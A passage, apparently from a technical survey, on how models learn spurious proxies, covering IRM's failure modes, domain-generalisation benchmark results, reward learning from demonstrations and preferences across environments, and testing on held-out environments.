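Kamath and colleagues show what this gap can allow, using a simplified Colored MNIST with two inputs, each +1 or −1. "Shape" disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and "colour" disagrees with probability β, which varies. They set α to 0.1 and train on two environments where β is 0.2 and 0.25, so shape predicts the label better in both. The table gives each predictor's output when shape is +1, and the outputs when shape is −1 mirror these. The loss is half the squared error, and always answering 0 gives a loss of 0.50.

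| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with the strictest penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the label by shape, so they are equally accurate. Their confidence differs, and IRMv1's depends on colour even more than the pooled-training predictor's does.

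The algebra explains why. Write a for the output when both inputs are +1, and b for the output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. IRMv1's condition in an environment is then

a²(1 − α − β + 2αβ) + b²(α + β − 2αβ) = a(1 − α − β) + b(β − α).

Both sides of the condition are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at every value, and even unlimited environments would rule out nothing further. One solution is to answer 0 every time, and another is the one we want, a = b = 1 − 2α. Two unwanted solutions with a + b = 1/(1 − 2α) also exist whenever α(1 − α) is below 1/8, which means α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536.

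Arjovsky and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in the original Colored MNIST, a noise level outside this range for squared error. But developers usually want a system whose legitimate features are right more than 85% of the time, which falls inside the range.

More environments can still help by changing which solution has the lowest average loss. In this example, IRMv1 finds the correct solution if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Adding one environment where colour is useless (β = 0.5) would raise the average from 0.225 to 0.32, which is within this range. Adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 would leave the average too low.

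The most telling sign of this failure is that reliance on colour grew as Kamath and colleagues increased the penalty weight λ. They also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST images with the same settings. IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss, and the model chosen by training score did no better than always answering 0. IRMv1 had clearly beaten pooled training on the original version of Colored MNIST.

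*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a different condition, that the average of output times label must be the same in every environment. In the two-input problem, that average is the right-hand side of the equation above. It stays constant as β changes only if a = b, so the predictor has to ignore colour. The paper reports nearly optimal results on image tasks with this method, MRI-v1. But its guarantee for linear problems still requires more environments than spurious dimensions. Its analysis also assumes that each label is equally common in every environment, which was far from true of Zech and colleagues' two hospitals.

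### Failures of exact IRM

Kamath and colleagues also describe two problems that would remain even if developers could apply IRM exactly. One arises when several predictors are invariant. In their example, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while another's ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is near the low end of that range in all the training environments, IRM picks it. Unequal errors across the training environments are a warning sign, and penalising those differences could favour the first predictor.

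The other problem is that correlations measured from finite data differ slightly from the true ones, so a predictor that is truly invariant no longer looks exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by slightly changing the probabilities in three environments, for instance from 0.25 to 0.245 and from 0.1 to 0.105. Only the predictor that always answers 0 then met IRMv1's condition exactly. With a moderate λ the results hardly changed, but above a certain value of λ the predictor suddenly collapsed to 0. If a system's outputs shrink towards a constant as λ rises, the developer should lower λ or collect more data from each environment.

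Methods that make features look alike across environments can discard legitimate features, as Arjovsky and colleagues objected. They can also keep a proxy that is equally common in every environment. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that such methods often align backgrounds, gender or colour instead of the features that matter. In its tests, which supplied a few unlabelled examples from the new environment, some existing methods did worse than training on the pooled data.

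### When no penalty weight works

Developers often respond to a disappointing result by tuning λ. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that sometimes no value of λ can work.

IRMv1 combines two goals, low average error and a low invariance penalty, with λ setting the weight on the penalty. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution is at least as good on both goals and better on one. In the two-input problem with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.11 and 0.4, the predictor that uses only shape isn't Pareto optimal. Both it and the unwanted predictor have a penalty of zero, but the shape predictor's loss is 0.18 in each environment, while the unwanted predictor's losses are about 0.12 and 0.22, which average 0.17. The unwanted predictor therefore scores better on the IRMv1 objective at every λ.

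The unwanted predictor's losses differ between environments, unlike the shape predictor's, so Chen and colleagues add V-REx's penalty on the variance of those losses as a third goal. They prove that in every two-input problem of this kind, whatever the value of α, the only predictors that satisfy both penalties are those that IRM itself would accept.

The extra penalty makes tuning harder, though. Minimising a weighted sum of error and penalty can miss a good compromise, even one that is Pareto optimal. Suppose three solutions have error and penalty scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and λ is the weight on the penalty. The third solution beats the first only if λ is below 2/3, and beats the second only if λ is above 3/2, so it is never the best of the three. Chen and colleagues' optimiser therefore adjusts the weights during training.

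Two signs of this kind of conflict are that the results change sharply with λ or with the length of ordinary training before the penalty begins, and that the training step that would reduce the average error tends to increase the penalty. Chen and colleagues report that their optimiser enabled IRMv1 to perform well on six datasets from the WILDS benchmark. They also propose a rule that uses both goals to choose among trained models, which improved the chosen models' performance by up to 10% across three other datasets.

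The proof assumes that shape is equally reliable in every environment. If the answers are inherently noisier in one city than another, V-REx's penalty pushes training in the wrong direction, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Adding it to IRMv1 may then do more harm than good.

### Legitimate features that are too hard to find

Even if the environments contain enough information and the objective is right, finding the legitimate features might take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct data in which one hidden combination of a few inputs predicts the label. They add a spurious feature equal to the label times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. Two environments are enough to identify the hidden combination, and an exhaustive search can find it from a manageable number of examples.

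The time such a search takes grows exponentially with problem size. Zhou and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially, would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. The assumption draws on the *planted clique* problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, which no known efficient algorithm solves when the group is small. They don't claim that their assumption follows from the hardness of planted clique, so the barrier is conditional on the assumption.

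In this construction, the proxy is easy to expose because its correlation with the label changes visibly between the two environments. The legitimate signal is hard to find, and would be even if the developers deleted the proxy. The result is relevant to proxies because a system that can't find the legitimate signal has little besides the proxy to learn from.

In simulations designed to be difficult, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best efficient method with up to 27 times fewer examples. The simulations had 20 features, 4 of them legitimate, so the search had only 4,845 sets of features to consider. Choosing 4 from 1,000 features would mean considering about 41 billion sets.

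Evidence from images is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared IRM trained on coloured digits with a network trained on the same digits in greyscale. With 500 training images, IRM's accuracy in the new environment was 72% and the greyscale network's was 82%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91% and 93%. Lack of data could explain the gap just as well as a computational barrier could, and Zhou and colleagues say the result doesn't prove hardness for deep networks.

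The practical sign they suggest is that accuracy keeps improving as the algorithm searches harder through the same data. The outlook is better if only a few features are legitimate, or if each spurious feature's own correlation with the label varies clearly between environments. In the second case, checking the features one at a time may be enough.

### The record on benchmarks

These failures would matter less if invariance methods usually worked in practice. The best-known test of this, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), compared pooled training with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to invent IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, gives every method the same network, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts. It holds out each environment in turn during training and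 then tests on it. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

No alternative beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average. The result depended on the method used to choose settings such as the penalty weight, as the accuracies below show.

| Data used to choose settings | Pooled training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best alternative, all datasets | Pooled training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
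|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment. This makes sense, because choosing settings by accuracy in the usual training environments favours reliance on colour. A developer facing an unknown city couldn't use the procedure in the last row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

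Tuning had a similar effect on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset for recognising toxic online comments, where it led to the weakest available penalty. A method with a very weak penalty is close to pooled training, so its score is little evidence of what invariance could achieve.

The environments in Terra Incognita, one of the DomainBed datasets, are real locations where automatic cameras photographed wild animals. With settings chosen on the training locations, pooled training reached 47.2% accuracy in new locations and IRM reached 47.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

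Pooled training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it a larger network and stronger augmentation than earlier studies had. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Randomly changing the colours of training images, for example, makes colour less useful as a shortcut. Their result doesn't mean that pooled training is safe with a smaller network and weaker augmentation.

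Later work has questioned whether the test environments were new to the networks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that pretrained weights may leak information about the test data, since a network pretrained on a large image collection may have already seen similar pictures. More recent methods score much higher, but they also start from networks trained on far more data. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether the extra data, rather than the methods, explains the progress.

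Comparisons from 2026 have not overturned the original finding. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept a pretrained network fixed, so that any difference in results would come from the training objective. IRM and pooled training both averaged 62.2% on one DomainBed dataset and were within half a point of each other on two more. The paper's own method, which tries to learn causal features, gained about two to four points.

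*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports results from 7,402 networks trained on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. On sentiment recognition, the best specialised method scored 66.6%, compared with 65.6% for pooled training. The gap was larger for diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where the best method, MOOSA, scored 78.2% and pooled training 69.9%. But MOOSA relies on extra learning tasks, such as solving jigsaws made from the data, rather than on an invariance penalty. JAT, which trains its features to hide which environment an example came from, scored 70.9% on the same task.

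### Whether the benchmarks could show a benefit

Defenders of robust training reasonably reply that many of these benchmarks may contain no proxy that fails in the test environment. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues base this argument on a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Across many models, higher accuracy in the training environments usually goes with higher accuracy in the new one.

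A harmful proxy should raise accuracy in training and lower it in a new environment. On Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that relies on colour does better in training than one that relies on shape, but far worse in testing. On some benchmarks, models with higher training accuracy also tend to do better in the new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks don't include the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

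Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had observed that in all of their datasets except Colored MNIST, changing the environment alters the images but probably not the relation between image and label. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is informative only if the spurious correlation reverses in the new environment or becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

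Average scores can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that searches the test data for groups of examples on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the standard test set. A search for this pattern may find some groups by chance, but these groups were also coherent in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

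This reply weakens DomainBed as evidence against invariance methods. If relying on a spurious feature doesn't lower accuracy in the test environment, a method that removes the feature has no advantage there. But this doesn't show that the methods work, and they have often struggled on tests where the spurious correlation reverses. On Colored MNIST, which is one such test, IRM scored at most about two points higher than pooled training when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings without test data. *Spawrious* (2023) introduced an image benchmark to test reversed correlations, and leading methods scored below 70% on its hardest versions.

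In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods vary substantially from one spurious correlation benchmark to another. They recommend choosing a method by its performance on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For a developer working with several cities, that means a benchmark where the suspected proxy varies between environments about as much as it does between those cities.

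Adding an environment where the proxy fails may also help more than adding a new penalty to the training method, provided that such an environment exists and the developer can find it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added one environment to Colored MNIST, where colour indicates the label in the usual direction in two environments and in the opposite direction in the third. The methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the others when colour in the added environment pointed in the usual direction, but the gap nearly closed when it pointed in the opposite direction.

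### A checklist for diagnosis

1. Train a pooled baseline with the same network, augmentation and tuning effort. If it does equally well in new places, look for evidence that the proxy fails in those places before concluding anything about the penalty.
2. See which penalty weight the tuning chose. If it is the smallest one available, the experiment hasn't really tested invariance.
3. Increase the weight in steps. If outputs collapse towards a constant, reduce the weight or collect more data per environment. If reliance on a suspected feature grows, try a different condition, such as Huh and Baidya's or an added V-REx penalty, after checking its assumptions about noise and label frequencies.
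4. Leave out each environment in turn, retrain, and measure the penalty there. A sharp rise suggests that the training environments are too few or too similar.
5. Edit the suspected feature, both within its training range and beyond it. A change in predictions only beyond the range suggests that the invariance doesn't extend past the training data.
6. Let the algorithm search longer on the same data. If accuracy keeps rising, the legitimate features may be present but hard to find.

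## Learning a reward function from several environments

The methods covered so far need someone to supply the right answers or a reliable reward. For a task like driving considerately, nobody can write the reward down. Developers can instead learn a reward function by watching experts or by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. They can then use it to train a system in places where there is no expert to watch. If the function rewards a proxy, the system will probably pursue the proxy too.

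*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an unknown reward function from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal for that function. In a single environment, many reward functions usually fit the behaviour.

### One route, two possible rewards

Suppose a developer watches a courier whose route to a customer crosses a market square. Reward A gives 10 points for reaching the customer. Reward B gives the same 10 points, plus 2 the first time the courier crosses the square. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. In the first town, the route across the square takes three steps and every other route takes longer, so crossing the square is best under both rewards. Watching the courier longer in that town wouldn't show the developer which reward the courier is pursuing.

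In a second town, the direct route takes three steps and avoids the square. The route across the square takes four steps and reaches the square on the second.

| Route in the second town | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Across the square | 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 | 6.56 + 2 × 0.9² = 8.18 |

If the courier goes direct, the developer can rule out B. A bonus below 0.9 is still possible, because it wouldn't be worth the extra step. A third town with two equally short routes, one of them across the square, could reveal even a tiny bonus.

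Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes the best policy. They also note that no observation can rule out a reward that is equal everywhere, since it makes all behaviour optimal. They call these cases *representational unidentifiability*. The courier's two rewards are an example of *experimental unidentifiability*, because they lead to different behaviour in some other environment, but not in the one observed so far.

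### How different the environments need to be

Amin and Singh first suppose that the observer can build any environment on a fixed set of states. The observer can then make the agent choose directly between two states, and test many pairs in one environment. The observer finds the best and worst states by repeated halving. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

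They also tried a weaker observer who could only add or remove walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.97 with the better of two methods of generating mazes at random, and 0.27 when an algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

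Observers of real cities mostly have to work with the environments that already exist. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that earlier work with several given environments aimed to reproduce good behaviour in those environments rather than to generalise to new tasks. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out when two given environments are enough to recover the reward itself.

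They assume an agent that chooses somewhat randomly and takes better actions more often, with a known number λ setting the amount of randomness. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) for the probability that this leads to state s′, and γ for the discount factor. For any function v whatever, the reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

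produces exactly the policy π, with v(s) as the value of being in state s. The problem is that an action may be popular because it pays at once or because it leads somewhere valuable, and the policy alone doesn't separate the two. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and perfect knowledge of the policy leaves 100 of them free.

Now suppose the observer also watches an agent with the same reward in an environment with different transition probabilities T̃, a different discount factor γ̃, or both. Cao and colleagues call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equation

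w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Two such environments determine the reward up to an added constant. They fix its scale as well, which Amin and Singh's method can't do, because the randomness in the agent's choices reveals how strong its preferences are.

The condition concerns what the agent's actions can change. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the driver can't affect in either city. A reward for sunshine would then never affect the driving, so it couldn't be identified, however much the two climates differ. Such a reward would do no harm unless a system trained on it could choose when or where to drive.

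A pair of environments can also satisfy the condition only barely. If the two are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues suggest checking for this with the singular values of the system of equations, which measure how much the system magnifies errors.

### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

If the courier always turns left at the bakery, a learned reward function might reward turning left there. That produces the right route in the first town, but the function still rewards turning left if roadworks close the street.

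Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this fault to *reward shaping*. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. In effect, the agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. But if the learned function depends only on the state and the action, it attaches the bonus to the action that led to s′ under the original dynamics. When the dynamics change, the bonus stays with that action and no longer cancels out.

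Their remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. They prove that no other kind of reward can give the right policy under every possible dynamics. The algorithm, AIRL, trains a policy and a *discriminator* against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the policy's, and the policy learns to make moves that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator scores a move by

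g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward to keep and h is there to absorb any shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant.

The proof also requires all states to be *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues point out that this condition alone isn't sufficient, since an agent with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward. For environments with random transitions, they also require each state to offer as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

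Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a small maze, they moved a wall to block the old path. Only the version of AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with −59 for a copy of the expert's original policy and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward.

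A state-only reward can't include a goal about actions, such as "brake gently", unless the state records the braking. On a standard running task where nothing changed between training and test, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

AIRL learns from one environment and relies on its assumption about the reward to cover the rest. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the expert demonstrate in several environments and choose each one in the light of what they have learned so far. They keep a probability distribution over candidate rewards R and pick the environment T that achieves

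max over T of min over π of E[V*(R,T) − V(π,R,T)].

The difference V*(R,T) − V(π,R,T) is the regret of policy π under R, and E averages it over the candidate reward functions. Unlike in regret-based training, the reward is unknown here, so the formula selects the environment where the lowest average regret any policy can achieve is highest.

For the courier, suppose A and B are equally likely. In the first town, one route is best under both, so the regret is 0 and there is nothing to learn. In the second town, the direct route loses 0.89 if B is true, for an average loss of 0.45. The route across the square loses 0.73 if A is true, for an average loss of 0.36. Even the better route has a regret of 0.36, so the algorithm picks the second town.

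In a maze task with three goal squares and patches of lava, the method located all the goals and most of the lava from two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. Randomly drawn mazes also did not reveal all three goals, and some had no solution.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then combined the idea with AIRL and tested it on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated robots. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. The table gives the returns of new policies trained on the learned rewards in 10 unseen environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

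| Demonstrations come from | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Learning from several environments was at least as good as learning from one on every task, and clearly better for the hopper. The evidence for choosing the environments carefully is weaker, because regret-based choice did best only in the maze and for the swimmer, both times by less than twice the standard error. For the swimmer, plain imitation of the expert scored 130, higher than any learned reward.

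The researchers made all of these environments by adding walls or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. They suggest that different cars, locations or times of day could serve the same purpose in driving. A developer with simulators of ten candidate cities could use the regret formula to decide where to record drivers next.

### When the experts want slightly different things

Combining demonstrations in this way assumes that every expert has the same reward. Drivers in two cities may share a goal but differ in their habits, and a reward learned from their pooled recordings can absorb those habits. (Driving data can test whether one reward function works in several cities, as a later section explains.)

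Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each demonstrator as an environment and add IRM's penalty to the training of the reward function. In the simplest version, the penalty is the squared difference between the average features of each demonstrator's paths and those of the paths that the learned reward predicts. If a feature is common in one demonstrator's paths and rare in another's, no single prediction can match both, so training tends to discard the feature.

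They first tried this in a grid where three groups of experts took different paths to the same corner, and one path had far more demonstrations than the others. The learned reward overfitted the paths in the data without the penalty but reflected all three paths with it, though the researchers judged this by looking at maps of the reward.

The larger test used five simulated robots with ten demonstrations each. The researchers learned a reward with AIRL, randomly changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy. The table gives the new policy's average return under the true reward.

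| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty worked better than no penalty for all five robots. But the smoothness penalty, which only stops the reward from changing abruptly and doesn't use the demonstrators' identities, did about as well for the hopper and half-cheetah. Much of the gain may therefore come from reducing overfitting rather than from comparing demonstrators.

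The variety among demonstrators was also artificial, because Ovinnikov and colleagues produced it by adding random noise to about 30% of a trained policy's actions. Drivers in one city have consistent habits, which random noise imitates poorly. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each robot, and they say the method's main limitation is that this weight depends on the data and environment.

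### Rewards learned from preferences

People can often say which of two attempts at a task was better even if they couldn't demonstrate it themselves. In *preference-based reward learning*, a network gives each attempt a total reward r. The standard model then sets the probability that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A at

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

and training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

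Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a network can pass the obvious check, predicting preferences it hasn't seen, and still be useless as a reward. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, using a known true reward to decide which attempt was better. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

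| Task | Accuracy on unseen preferences | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth instead of the intended absolute distance. The two are equal in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling below zero past the mouth, so it rewards the robot for moving the spoon behind the head.

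The bad feeding policy failed because it successfully optimised the wrong reward, not because it was poorly trained. It averaged 277 under the learned reward but −27 under the true reward, while the good policy averaged 124 and 129 respectively.

The unseen comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data, so they contained few situations that distinguish the proxy from the goal. Optimisation then led the robot into those situations. The distribution of data that a learned reward is applied to can therefore change even if the system stays in the same place.

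Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task, where the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. It didn't help with feeding, because the network misused a relevant input, the distance between spoon and mouth. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, so higher accuracy didn't reliably mean better behaviour.

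Tien and colleagues recommend using data that cover more kinds of situations and collecting more preferences during training. Recordings from a second site could help with the feeding proxy if patients there faced the other way relative to the robot. The spoon would then approach from the opposite side, and a smaller signed distance would no longer mean a better attempt.

### Reward models that ignore the picture

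A similar fault appears in reward models for systems that answer questions about images, which should check each answer against the picture. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained each reward model on one of three public preference datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested it on all three. The models chose the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on new examples from their own dataset, but only 68.1% on the other two. One model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own dataset and 47.8% on one of the others, which is worse than guessing.

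The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing. On the models' own datasets, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points, so the text alone was nearly enough to predict the preferred answer. This happens in POVID because its creators made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones, so extra description that the question didn't ask for usually marks the rejected answer.

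To counter this, Li and colleagues train a second model that never sees the images. If L is the main model's error on an example and Lₜ is the text-only model's, the example gets the weight

Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).

Suppose the main model's error is 0.5 on each of two examples. If the text-only model's error is 0.1 on the first and 2 on the second, the first gets a weight of 0.17 and the second gets 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the picture matters. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

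The gain also appeared when the researchers used reward models to choose among a system's answers. The system wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On one benchmark, the system scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with a standard reward model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with the reweighted version.

The environments here are existing datasets, not variations designed for the experiment. They differ because their creators produced and labeled answers in different ways, not because the users lived in different places. Each model trained on only one dataset, so the improvement comes from the text-only model rather than from comparing environments. The method works only if developers already suspect that the text is the shortcut, and it would reduce the weight of good examples when the text really does answer the question.

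Comparing the datasets could have exposed at least one shortcut without that suspicion. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback's, but in only 31.5% of POVID's. A reward model that scores longer answers higher would therefore do better than chance on the first two and worse than chance on the third. Length is only part of the problem, though, because the text-only models' accuracy on their own datasets fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the test sets for length.

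## Testing in an environment held out of training

Li and colleagues' reward models looked accurate until the researchers tried them on datasets from other sources. Developers can test any trained system in a similar way by keeping a whole environment out of training and measuring performance there. Poor performance can have causes other than a proxy, however, and a system that performs well may still be pursuing one.

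### How to run the test

Setting aside random examples isn't enough, because every city would then supply both training and test data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with models that predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The models scored 34.4% on randomly chosen test molecules, but 27.2% on molecules whose core structures never appeared in training.

Data from near the test site can also leak into training, so Suomela and colleagues removed every recording made within 95 km of their test site. Leaks through pretraining are harder to prevent. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends training from scratch, or starting from a network pretrained without human labels, and using several test environments.

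Testing in only one held-out environment can give a misleading result. Koh and colleagues examined a dataset on where the protein MAX attaches to DNA in different cell types. A model scored 68.3 on the cell types it was trained on and 45.0 on liver cells, a drop of 23 points. When each of the eight cell types was held out in turn, the corresponding averages were 64.9 and 59.6, a drop of only 5. The liver cells came from a donor's tissue, while the others were cell lines grown in laboratories. A developer who tested only on liver, or never on liver, would have misjudged how well the model handles new cell types.

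Rotating the held-out environment among ten cities takes ten training runs, and none of them produces the final system, which the developer trains on all ten cities. It therefore makes sense to reserve at least one more city that no run uses, and to test the final system there.

Developers should report the average score, the worst score and the score for each environment. Even one environment's score can hide failures on some groups of examples. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes results from an algorithm that Salaudeen and colleagues built to find such groups in test data. They trained thousands of models and found that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6–75% of the data from a new setting. Chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest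 cavity. The researchers separated out the examples that models misjudged most, so that they wouldn't mistake difficult cases for spurious correlations.

The test environment must play no part in choosing settings. Koh and colleagues choose them on separate validation environments, which they use for neither training nor testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had got better results with data held out from the training environments, but on the WILDS datasets separate validation environments worked as well or better, perhaps because those datasets contain many more environments. The rule also covers informal tuning. If a developer sees a poor result in the test city, changes the training and tests there again, that city has become a validation environment, and the final test must use a new city.

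### Why a score drops

Learning a proxy is only one of several possible reasons for a system to score low in a new environment. The table applies five of these reasons to the car that should give way to pedestrians.

| Cause | Example in the new city | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | The car slows for painted stripes, but people cross elsewhere | Compare scenes that differ only in the stripes |
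| Harder environment | Parked vans hide people until the last moment | Train a system on local data and see whether it also does badly |
| Missing skill | The car can't recognise people pushing handcarts | Look for erratic behaviour, and see whether a few examples cure it |
| Different labelling | The local contractor marks people waiting at the kerb as "crossing" | Have one contractor relabel samples from both cities |
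| Changed rule | Local law gives cars priority away from marked crossings | Give the system the local rule as an input |

Arithmetic can narrow the choice. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes Z₀(x) for the average error on input x in the old environment and Z₁(x) for the average error on the same input in the new one. With E₀ and E₁ as averages over the inputs found in each environment, the rise in error is

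(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The first term comes from a different mix of inputs, and the second comes from a changed relation between inputs and right answers. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and a tenth of the scenes in its home city are at night, so it misses 6.5% overall. In a new city where half the scenes are at night, it would miss 12.5% at the same rates, so the first term is 6 points. If it misses 30% at night there, the total is 17.5% and the second term is 5 points.

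The split is only meaningful for inputs that occur in both places, since nobody can measure the old error rate on scenes the old city never had. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the two environments on their shared inputs, and separately measures how much of the drop comes from moving between those inputs and the ones typical of each place. A large change in error rate on the shared inputs is a reason to check the labels and the local rules.

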